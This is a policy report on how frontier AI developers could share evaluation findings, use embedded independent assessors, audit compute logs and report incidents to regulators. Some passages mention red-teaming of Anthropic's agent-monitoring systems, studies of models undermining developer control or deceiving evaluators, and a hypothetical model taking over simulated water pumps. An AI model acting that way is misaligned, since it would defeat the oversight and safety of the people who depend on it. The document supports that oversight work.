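Access to the findings would depend on the recipient's role. The assessed company and the body that licenses assessors would receive the full report. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to correct something. A business using the model would learn how the model performed in that use. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous patterns from many assessments. The public would receive a short statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limits.

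Rival developers do not receive C's full report, so A, B and C would need to add a rule for themselves. The assessor could tell A and B which fields of C's evaluation report it had checked and whether they were accurate, without passing on the evidence. It should also be allowed to report that it had too little evidence to decide. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a valid result, so that a company cannot pass an assessment by withholding information.

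Most of the bodies the proposal needs do not exist, and the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' own staff. The fund might therefore choose among the same few organisations that developers choose now. Kalkar and colleagues also want assessors to cover everyday uses of AI, such as school tutoring, which would give the same people more to cover.

They criticise the growing use of embedded assessors because it lets developers set the terms of independent evaluation. But how much an assessor can see is a separate question from who appoints them, so a fund could appoint an assessor to work inside C. A, B and C could try this without a new law by paying fixed fees to the host body and letting it assign assessors from a published list.

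American law only partly requires independent verification. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that sets up official recognition for verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require assessments every six months.

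### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, developers still chose their own assessors. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Both companies had already hosted short assessments.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this pilot uncovered several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's staff had missed.

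METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good example of partial access. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues. The investigators could study the behaviour in the records they had, but could not rerun the model to test an explanation. They would also have struggled to notice a missing record.

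Anthropic's current arrangement with METR goes much further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, NDTV reports. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the hidden text.

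The architecture is off limits because Anthropic fears leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR is now assessing OpenAI as well, so without this separation an evaluator could accidentally reveal one company's plans to the other.

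Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
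- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

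Of the four projects, Transluce's comes closest to checking whether an accurately reported result came from a weak test. All four concern models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, not the accuracy of its compute totals.

OpenAI gives its assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each project needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That is a fair reading of the pledge, although access limited to one project may be enough for a narrow question such as Transluce's. It is less suitable for finding omitted results, because the evaluator may not know which other project to ask about.

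### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies a similar idea to more companies. President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests.

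On 3 December, the White House and the companies agreed on dates, CNA reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for setting up internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

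These dates concern setting up the process, and a company could meet both before its auditor had examined anything. The auditor will check whether the company's controls work, not whether its evaluation reports are accurate. A, B and C could ask their auditors to check both, since the evidence overlaps. Each company still hires its own auditor, which leaves the conflict of interest that Kalkar and colleagues want to remove.

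### Checking compute against other records

A developer's training logs list which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Because the developer writes the logs itself, the host body needs to compare them with records that other companies also hold.

| Record | Who else holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The chip maker or seller | How many chips A has bought | Rented chips, and how A uses any of them |
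| Cloud bills | The cloud company | How many chips A rented, and for how long | Chips that A owns |
| Power use | The electricity supplier | Whether a site uses more power than the reported chips need | Sites that nobody has listed |
| Training logs | Usually nobody | The stated purpose of each job | Anything A left out |

The auditor should get the outside records directly from the seller, cloud company or electricity supplier, because copies that pass through A are weaker evidence. These records show the most computing A could have done, and the auditor then uses the logs to find out how A divided that computing. A mismatch can also come from a different method of counting FLOP, so the auditor should compare chip-hours first.

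All these records already exist for ordinary business reasons, but using them to check developers' compute reports is still mostly a proposal. Compute accounting means tracking computing power closely enough to confirm how a company used it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically difficult, and they expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about compute on trust.

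### What 300 random checks can find

Suppose A has 100,000 H100 chips and logs all 216 million chip-hours from a 90-day quarter, but records 1% of them as serving customers when they were used for training. An auditor picks 300 chip-hours at random and checks each one against the code that ran, the files it saved and A's customer records.

If 1% of chip-hours are described incorrectly and an auditor checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are described correctly is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

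The number of checks an auditor needs depends on the share of chip-hours that A misdescribed, and hardly at all on the length of the log. For a 95% chance of finding an error, the auditor needs about 100 checks if the share is 3%, 300 if it is 1%, and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. The designer should therefore decide what size of error matters. At 40% utilisation, 1% of A's chip-hours for the quarter amounts to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would use just over 3% of the quarter's chip-hours, and 300 checks would almost certainly find it.

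This calculation requires several things of the auditor and A:

- **The auditor must sample chip-hours, not jobs.** If the log contains 50,000 jobs and the misdescribed training run is one of them, 300 randomly chosen jobs have only a 0.6% chance of including it.
- **The auditor must recognise an error on seeing it.** If each check catches only half of the errors it lands on, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to restore it to 95%.
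- **A must not know the sample in advance.** A can give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the complete log before the auditor draws the sample, so that any later change to the log will show.

One wrong label may be a clerical mistake, so the auditor should check the rest of the job and similar jobs before accusing A of anything.

The method cannot detect a cluster that A leaves out of the log. Suppose A has another 20,000 H100s at a site it has not reported. The auditor samples only from the log, so it would find no chip-hours from that site even if it checked all 216 million logged chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the missing chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter, enough for a run six times the European threshold.

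**A second source** that does not depend on the log could reveal the cluster. If A bought the chips, the seller's records would show 120,000 deliveries, against 100,000 chips in the log. If A rented them at $2 per chip-hour, an invented but plausible price, the cloud company's bills would include about $86 million for chips missing from the log. Power records would help if the auditor knew about the site, since the cluster would use about 28 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment.

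The auditor should check both purchases and rentals, because A could get compute either way. A's financial accounts are a good place to start, since they should include spending on both. A may have an innocent explanation for a difference between these records and its report, such as chips still in boxes or resold to someone else, but it should be able to show where those chips are.

### Signed hardware records and proofs of training

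Researchers would like to replace some of this paperwork with evidence produced by the chips. An early design came from Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which described how a government could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break rules on training. The design has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
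2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshots.
3. Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can build up a large unrecorded stock.

Tracking ownership deals with the missing cluster, because an inspector cannot take snapshots from chips that nobody knows about.

An inspector can check a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose A saves 1,000 copies of its model during training. The inspector picks one, repeats the segment of training between it and the next copy using A's code and data, and compares the results. They may differ slightly because chips do not always round numbers in the same way. Repeating 300 of the 1,000 segments would take 30% of the original compute, which is far too expensive. If A saved 100,000 copies, repeating 300 of the shorter segments would take only 0.3%. But for a model the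 size of Llama 3.1 405B, those copies would fill about 81,000 terabytes, even at two bytes per parameter. The designer has to balance the cost of storing copies against that of repeating the training.

Later work combines hardware with other evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Using several approaches makes sense because a fault in a chip would not stop an employee from reporting a hidden cluster.

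Brundage and colleagues assign these tools to their two highest levels. At level 3, cryptographic records would show where the figures in a developer's compute accounts came from and link them to actual training. At level 4, chips would sign statements about their condition and the software they were running, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Some AI chips can already sign such statements for cloud security, but using them to confirm how much training a company has done remains a proposal. As with a sealed test, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its signature.

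Developers A, B and C can start with existing records. Once a year, an auditor appointed by the host body could compare each developer's chip purchases and cloud bills with the chips in its log, and then check 300 random chip-hours. The auditor would tell the government whether the totals matched, and the other two developers only that it had completed the check. The developers could also try signed hardware records on one small cluster, where the auditor already knows the right answer and can see whether the new method produces it.

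## Meeting regulators' needs without discouraging candour

Auditors can check what developer B reports, but B's staff decide what to write down. They will write less if a frank sentence could later support a fine or a lawsuit. A regulator, meaning a public agency that can demand reports and punish developers, most wants to read those frank sentences.

### Where interests differ and where they meet

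Developers want a narrow reporting duty and control over how recipients use their reports. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement gives its members both. In May 2026 the Forum set out nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety or security. For example, Google may use a finding from OpenAI to train a model to fix a known safety gap, but not to make its next model generally more capable. None of the nine uses allows a member to pass a finding to a government, although the Forum says it is exploring how to share with government partners. Developers also want protection from liability, which a private agreement between them cannot provide.

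Regulators want reports from every developer whose model might be dangerous, including those that would never join a club. They want comparable data, so that they can tell whether one model is more dangerous than another or has only been tested more thoroughly. They also want a warning before anyone is hurt, and grounds for enforcement if a developer has been reckless. Enforcement causes most of the conflict with candour, because the best evidence against a developer will often be its own report.

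Regulators and developers still share many interests. If the rules require a report on every odd answer from a chatbot, developers pay to write thousands of reports and officials miss the important ones. Both sides need definitions clear enough that two companies would classify the same event the same way, and both lose if a report leaks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information from a government institute that shares their secrets too widely, unless a law requires them to provide it.

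Agencies also have their own interests. An official who receives B's warning and does nothing may be blamed if an attack follows. That gives the official a reason to demand a lot of paperwork, which looks diligent, or to prefer that B explain the problem by telephone.

A government may also want to promote its national industry. Thurnherr writes that sharing could damage a country's lead in AI, among other things. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. No motive appears in the reported wording, but in March the administration called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

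American aviation had a similar conflict. Until 1996, the law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote air travel as well as make it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote air travel after a fatal crash raised doubts about combining the two. A designer should check an agency's other responsibilities before choosing it to receive reports.

### When a report brings a penalty or immunity

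If sharing a finding leads to a penalty, developers will share less. In the basic version of the earlier game between A and B, an expected penalty of 3 on each report would raise the chance of detection needed for sharing from 7.4% to 26%. Kolt and colleagues point out that a legal duty to disclose test results may also lead some developers to test less rigorously.

Full immunity discourages developers from repairing the weaknesses they report. Suppose a developer can repair a weakness for $10 million and expects to pay $15 million in damages if it doesn't. It will make the repair. But if a report gave it full immunity, it could send the report, skip the repair and save $10 million, while its users bore the harm.

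A narrower safe harbour would stop a regulator from using B's report as evidence, but the regulator could still prove the same failure from a customer's records or a separate inspection. The designer must still check how much this protection lowers B's expected damages. B would make the repair if they fell from $15 million to $12 million, but not if they fell to $8 million.

American cybersecurity law has a protection of this kind. Besides its antitrust exemption, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 gives companies liability and privacy protection when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The Act also bars agencies from using the shared threat information for enforcement against a company's lawful activities, but lets them use it to write rules against cyber threats. The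 same arrangement would suit evaluation findings, since a regulator could use B's report to decide which dangers its rules should cover, but not to punish B.

### The Forum's argument for separate channels

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep sharing between developers separate from reporting to regulators, so that a developer can tell others about a strange result without having to notify a regulator. Developers would share near misses and other early signs of trouble voluntarily, and file formal reports only for events above a clear threshold. The Forum also wants deadlines that allow time for analysis, because a company that has to explain an incident too soon will do so unreliably.

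This division takes away the regulator's early warning. An agency that receives only incident reports may learn of a danger only after someone has been hurt. A, B and C could all know that their models can attack a power grid without their government knowing. B would also be the first to decide whether its finding was a reportable incident or only an early sign, and it would have good reasons to call it an early sign.

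A legislature could meet both concerns by requiring B to notify the government when it finds that a model has certain abilities, whether or not it has told A and C. Sharing the finding would then not trigger a duty to report. B would still have some reason not to share, because A and C could become witnesses to what it knew and when. Deadlines are easier to settle, since B can report the facts first and explain the causes later.

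### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such hazards. But the FAA also punishes pilots, who were reluctant to confess to it. In 1976 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, began to receive the reports instead, because it has no power over a pilot's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

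1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. NASA's analysts screen the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, they forward it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. For any other report, the analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and remove details that could identify anyone.
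4. NASA puts the anonymous account in a public database. If the hazard is urgent, it also alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The stamped slip gives the reporter limited protection. The FAA can still investigate the event using other evidence and record a violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the reporter filed within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows someone is not competent to fly. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself in an enforcement case, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

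NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year, so people in aviation are clearly willing to use the system. That number does not show how many accidents the system has prevented, or whether pilots report their worst mistakes as readily as small ones. Since reporting is voluntary, reports about one runway may jump because it has become more dangerous or only because pilots have started talking about it.

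### What carries over to a handful of developers

**Anonymity** does not transfer well to a small group of developers. If the only members are A, B and C, and the host body sends C an unsigned report, C knows that it came from A or B and has an even chance of guessing which. With six members the chance is still one in five, even before C looks for clues in the type of test. Kolt and colleagues would send unsigned reports mainly to developers and outside experts, and would name the developer to any government that can keep the name secure. This makes sense, because officials need to know whose model is dangerous before they can ask the developer to fix it.

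Individual employees are more like pilots. If the three developers have 6,000 technical staff between them, an engineer could report rushed testing at "a frontier developer" with a fair chance of staying anonymous, unless only ten people worked on the project. According to Kodama and Chen, California already bars developers from retaliating against risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

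**A neutral recipient** would also work well for AI reporting. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures. NIST does not fine AI developers, so it could play much the same role as NASA.

The exclusions need changes. B should get no protection for a crime, harm that has already happened, or a result it deliberately hid. A rule requiring five years without a violation would not suit a company that runs thousands of tests, because one early violation would remove its protection for most of the models it is likely to build in that time. The designer could instead refuse protection when B reports the same weakness twice without trying to repair it. The 10-day limit and the stamped receipt could stay.

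The aviation system also depends on the FAA's promise to waive its own fines. The host body cannot make that promise because it has no public fines to waive. B would need a promise from each agency that could punish it, since a waiver from California would not bind the European Commission.

### Deciding which government sees what

Kolt and colleagues combine these protections with rules on who receives what. In their cybersecurity example, only governments would learn which cloud companies and data centres a developer uses for training, and which known flaws remain in its software. Governments, rival developers and outside experts would all receive the results of attacks on the developer's defences, evidence that a model can write malicious software, and full reports on any theft of model weights. Rivals would receive this information only if they contributed their own.

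The proposal has a voluntary version and a legal one. In the voluntary version, developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. If developer B deposited $50 million and recovered $10 million a year, the deposit would give B a strong incentive at first but none after five years, so B would need to keep topping it up.

In the legal version, a safe harbour would protect developers from liability arising from taking part, and the government would penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. Both are needed because a safe harbour alone would protect careless reports as much as careful ones. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying safe harbours from environmental and financial regulation but do not settle how broad the protection should be, and the repair example above is a reason to keep it narrow.

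A government that receives B's report then has to decide whether to tell its allies. Thurnherr asks two questions about anything the British or American institute might send to its international counterparts: whether it contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. The answers produce three groups:

- **Share by default:** standards for evaluations, testing software and definitions of an AI incident.
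- **Decide case by case:** detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and evaluation results shared after a model's release.
- **Hold back for now:** results from unreleased models, access to those models, and companies' reports of cyber incidents.

An institute might still share something from the last group with one trusted ally. B's finding about an unreleased model would fall into this group. That protects B but could leave another country unaware of an ability that someone might soon use against it. Thurnherr allows that less detailed reports of cyber incidents might be safe to share. Similarly, B's government could name the ability and the systems at risk without giving the method. Thurnherr also expects the balance to change if institutes gain the power to compel disclosure, since they would depend less on companies' goodwill.

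### What the laws require

The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The table also includes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
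| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably close to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
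| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only officials who need to know, plus state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

The European deadlines come from the Code, which companies can sign voluntarily as one way to comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen explain that a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer can therefore report quickly and explain the cause later, which addresses much of the Forum's concern about deadlines. In California, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the larger ones face the penalty.

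Unlike the California law, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits. Its rules on recipients, deadlines, confidentiality and penalties may also differ, so a designer should check them in the statute.

The definitions of an incident differ as much as the deadlines. Suppose a thief copies B's weights but nobody has yet been harmed. The European code requires B to report the theft within five days, and the federal bill would give it 72 hours. California would not require a report, because its rule on stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury.

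A, B and C could save themselves work by agreeing on a common first notice. If B sent it within two days of learning of an incident, B would meet every deadline in the table except the 24-hour ones, and could later add whatever else each law requires. Officials in different places would also receive the same facts in the same order, which would give them some of the comparable data they want.

Some duties apply even when nothing has gone wrong. Larger developers must normally send California summaries of internal risk every three months. Around the time they release a model, signatories to the European code give the AI Office a report on its risks.

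### The federal bill and the Paris declaration

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let only officials with a specific need to know see incident reports. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and could then sue a developer that broke the bill's reporting rules. The section that creates the reporting duties does not bar the attorneys general from using a report as evidence. In aviation, by contrast, NASA reads pilots' reports but cannot punish the pilots.

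The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

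Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any unfinished bill must then be reintroduced. A, B and C should therefore expect to deal with several state laws for some time.

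The Paris declaration of 9 November has wider geographical reach but no legal force. Its signatories promised to share more information and develop early-warning systems, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). They include six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and 10 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies also agreed to shut down systems that go wrong, BetaKit reports, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed. The declaration could encourage B to warn the French government of a danger, but France could not use it to fine B for failing to do so.

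### One alarming result and three routes

Suppose B tests an unreleased model on a simulated water-treatment plant, and the model takes control of the pumps in 6 of 20 attempts. It has harmed nobody and reached nothing outside the test, but B's engineers already use it in their own work. A and C should test their models for the same ability, and a government might want to warn water companies.

B could probably keep this from governments for some time without breaking the law. The result is not a critical safety incident under California law, so the state might not learn of it until B's next quarterly summary, and then only if B treated it as a risk from internal use. The AI Office might not learn of it until B released the model in Europe.

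The table compares three ways of connecting the exchange to a government, on the assumption that B sends its first warning two days after the test.

| | Separate channels | Escalation by the host body | Direct reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C hear | Day 2 | Day 2 | When the agency tells them |
| The government hears | Up to three months later, or at release | Day 4 | Day 2 |
| Developers outside the exchange | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if a law requires reports |

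**With separate channels**, B can describe the result frankly because no official will read it. A and C can start testing at once, but water companies get no warning. If a criminal later used a similar model to attack a real plant, the public would learn that three developers had known about the danger, and the exchange might be shut down after an inquiry.

**With escalation**, the agreement lists findings that the host body must pass to a named agency, such as any successful attack on simulated critical infrastructure. The staff take two days to confirm with B that the result fits the list. They then tell the agency what the model was able to do, the test conditions, what B has fixed so far and whom to contact at B, but leave out the prompts. B can add comments to the notice but cannot stop it.

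B will know which triggers are on the list and may try to avoid them. If the trigger were a success rate of 25%, B could give the model fewer tokens until the rate fell to 20%. A trigger of a single success is harder to avoid, although B could still decide not to run the test. The agreement should therefore require each member to run certain tests. Staff whose salaries come from B may also hesitate to report B, so an outsider should review the findings that the host body decided not to pass on. Because no list will cover every danger, an independent board member should be able to approve other escalations.

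**Direct reporting** gets the warning to officials soonest and can cover developers that refuse to join the exchange. But A and C then depend on the agency to tell them, which could take weeks if officials classify the report or fear blame for releasing it. B's lawyers would also examine every sentence, so the first version might say only that the model had shown "some relevant capability".

Nobody can calculate in advance how much escalation would reduce candour. Suppose developers would share 20 serious findings a year through separate channels, and 12 of them would fit the list. If escalation led developers to withhold 3 of the 12, the government would hear promptly about the other 9, which would probably justify losing the 3. If they withheld 10, the government would hear about only 2, and A, B and C would no longer share most of their findings on the most dangerous abilities with each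 other.

A, B and C should choose escalation with a short list. Before they start, they should ask the agency to promise in writing not to use an escalated notice as evidence against the developer that made the finding. The agency would still be free to act on evidence from other sources. Developers should report incidents that cause harm directly to the government, whatever the host body does. If a legislature later extends the list to developers outside the exchange, it could let the host body's notice count as a member's legal report, so that B would not have to report the same result twice.

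## Testing the design and revising it

A designer cannot work out from the rules whether escalation would lead developers to withhold 3 serious findings a year or 10, because that depends on how the developers' engineers and lawyers react. Some people who design institutions want to get the rules right before anyone uses them, while others expect to learn most of what matters from seeing the rules used.

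### The case for getting the rules right first

Designers can find many faults by analysis, without running a pilot. In the repeated game between developers A and B, for example, a known end date gave both of them a reason to stop sharing.

Early mistakes can also become hard to correct. Once A, B and C have written software and hired staff around one form, every change to it costs money, and a member that gains from a voting rule will defend it. The Frontier Model Forum expects today's norms and institutions to be difficult to revise if a major incident forces people to make decisions under pressure. Kalkar and colleagues similarly worry that "momentum is outpacing design" for independent verification organisations. They warn that legal mandates without sound institutions leave oversight open to capture by the industry, and that rebuilding those institutions later for people the designers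 overlooked is wasteful.

The Forum's point about timing also supports early trials like its own. If an accident is likely to make the rules hard to change, designers need to find the faults before it happens.

### What economists learned from designing markets

In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) describes redesigning the system that matches American doctors with their first jobs. None of the theorems in his book on matching applied directly, because the market had complications such as married couples who needed two jobs in the same city. The theory showed that such complications might cause problems, but not how common or serious those problems would be. Computer simulations showed that some of the worst problems were rare in a large market.

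The history of that market shows how fixing one problem can create another. By the 1940s, hospitals were hiring students two years before they graduated. In 1945 the medical schools stopped this by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a fixed date. But students who held one offer and hoped for a better one now waited until the last moment to answer, so waiting lists barely moved and people made hasty decisions that they sometimes did not honour. After several years of changing the deadlines, the profession set up a central clearinghouse. The clearinghouse soon replaced its first algorithm, which had given people bad incentives, with one that filled more than 95% of positions into the 1970s.

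A two-day deadline for warnings could have a similar effect on A, B and C. It would stop late reports, but developers might meet the deadline by sending reports with little detail.

Participants can also exploit a detail that looks harmless. After the US government began auctioning radio licences in 1994, bidders used the last three digits of their six-digit bids to name particular licences and so signal to rivals. The government stopped this in 1997 by allowing only preset bid amounts. An Australian bidder had already used a different trick, making a series of high bids and withdrawing them one by one until it got two licences cheaply. The American rules prevented this from the start by making anyone who withdrew a winning bid pay the difference if the licence then sold for less. The host body should study other exchanges for tricks like these, but should still expect some member to find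 an unintended use for a field on the form. For instance, A could use the letters that identify its checkpoints to tell B how close A is to a release.

Roth still uses matching theory, which singles out "stable" results, in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Some British medical regions had tried clearinghouses that produced stable results and others had tried ones that didn't, and most of the unstable ones had failed. But the regions differed in other ways too, so Kagel and Roth tested two of the systems in a laboratory.

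Each market had 12 people, half acting as employers and half as workers, who could earn $4 to $16 from a match. Matching one period early cost them $1, and two periods early cost $2. Each group first played 10 markets without a clearinghouse, and many people matched early despite the cost. Each group then played 15 more markets with either Edinburgh's stable system or Newcastle's unstable one available in the last period. In the first five of these, early matching was about the same under both systems. By the last five, only the stable system had reduced it.

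An experimenter who stopped after five rounds would have concluded that the choice of system made no difference. If A, B and C exchange one report a quarter, five rounds take 15 months. They would learn faster from items they can exchange weekly, such as notices of faults in test environments.

### Rules that everyone expects to change

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin make revision part of the design. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define experimentalist governance by four features, which A, B and C could adopt as follows:

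1. The members, the host body and outsiders set a provisional goal and a way to measure it. They might decide that a developer should be able to rerun another's test within a week of receiving the report.
2. Each developer chooses how to reach the goal. A might assign a permanent team, while B might rely on whoever is free.
3. In return for that freedom, each reports its results regularly, and the others compare them with their own.
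4. The members revise the goal, the measure and the decision-making rules in response. If nobody can rerun a test within a week but everybody can in three, the problem may be the goal or the form.

The approach is meant for situations where nobody can identify the right solution in advance and no single participant can impose one. Both conditions hold among frontier developers. Sabel and Zeitlin also argue, in *Experimentalist governance*, that people sometimes have to develop their precise goals, as well as their methods, while working on the problem.

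One of Sabel and Zeitlin's examples is the certification of sustainable timber, where the Forest Stewardship Council competed with a programme led by business. Retailers and government buyers compared the two in public, which pushed the business programme to raise its standards and the Council to make certification cheaper and more practical, though the two still differed on important issues. Sabel and Zeitlin also admit that many of the international arrangements they describe were too new to judge how well they would work, and that one powerful participant may be able to block an agreement.

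Comparison is harder when participants have secrets. A, B and C can safely compare how long their lawyers take to clear a report or how many times their staff have rerun a test, but they cannot share everything that affects those numbers, such as which large training run kept B's evaluators busy in March.

### How a trial can mislead

A, B and C could skew the pilot in their favor by choosing easy measures and behaving unusually well for a year, then present the result as proof that no law is necessary. An outsider should therefore choose some of the measures, and before the pilot starts, the members should agree to publish the results whatever they are.

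**A small trial may succeed because it is small.** Of the British clearinghouses with unstable results, only the two smallest survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital. Each matched the graduates of one medical school with jobs at that school's teaching hospitals. In a later experiment that Roth cites, their system did no better than the kind that had failed elsewhere when the markets were otherwise identical. Similarly, an exchange among three developers whose safety staff know one another could survive bad rules, then break down when a tenth member joins.

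A pilot can show whether warnings arrive and whether people act on them, but serious accidents are so rare that two years without one is little evidence that the exchange prevents them. Suppose A, B and C run the exchange for two years without a serious accident, which gives them six accident-free developer-years. Even if each developer had a 39% chance of an accident every year, they would still get through all six about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a yearly chance above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 accident-free developer-years.

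These objections apply less to market design. The doctors' clearinghouse now makes more than 20,000 matches a year, and the auctions had run more than two dozen times by 2002. An AI exchange might handle only a handful of serious findings a year, so its designers will learn more slowly and have to rely more on analysis.

### What to calculate and what to observe

A designer can sort the questions by how predictable the answers are, and then by how hard it would be to undo a mistake.

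| Question | What the designer can know beforehand | What use will show | If the designer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will random checks find a false entry in a compute log? | The odds, for an error of a given size | How often auditors recognise an error | Add checks |
| Which members can win a vote? | Every possible majority | Whether some members always vote together | Hard to change, because the winners must agree |
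| Will developers send more if only contributors receive reports? | The direction | How many more, and how thin they are | Change the rule |
| How many reports will arrive? | A very wide range | The actual number | Hire staff or narrow the definition |
| Will members classify the same event in the same way? | Obvious gaps in the wording | Disputes over real cases | Rewrite it, and lose comparison with old reports |
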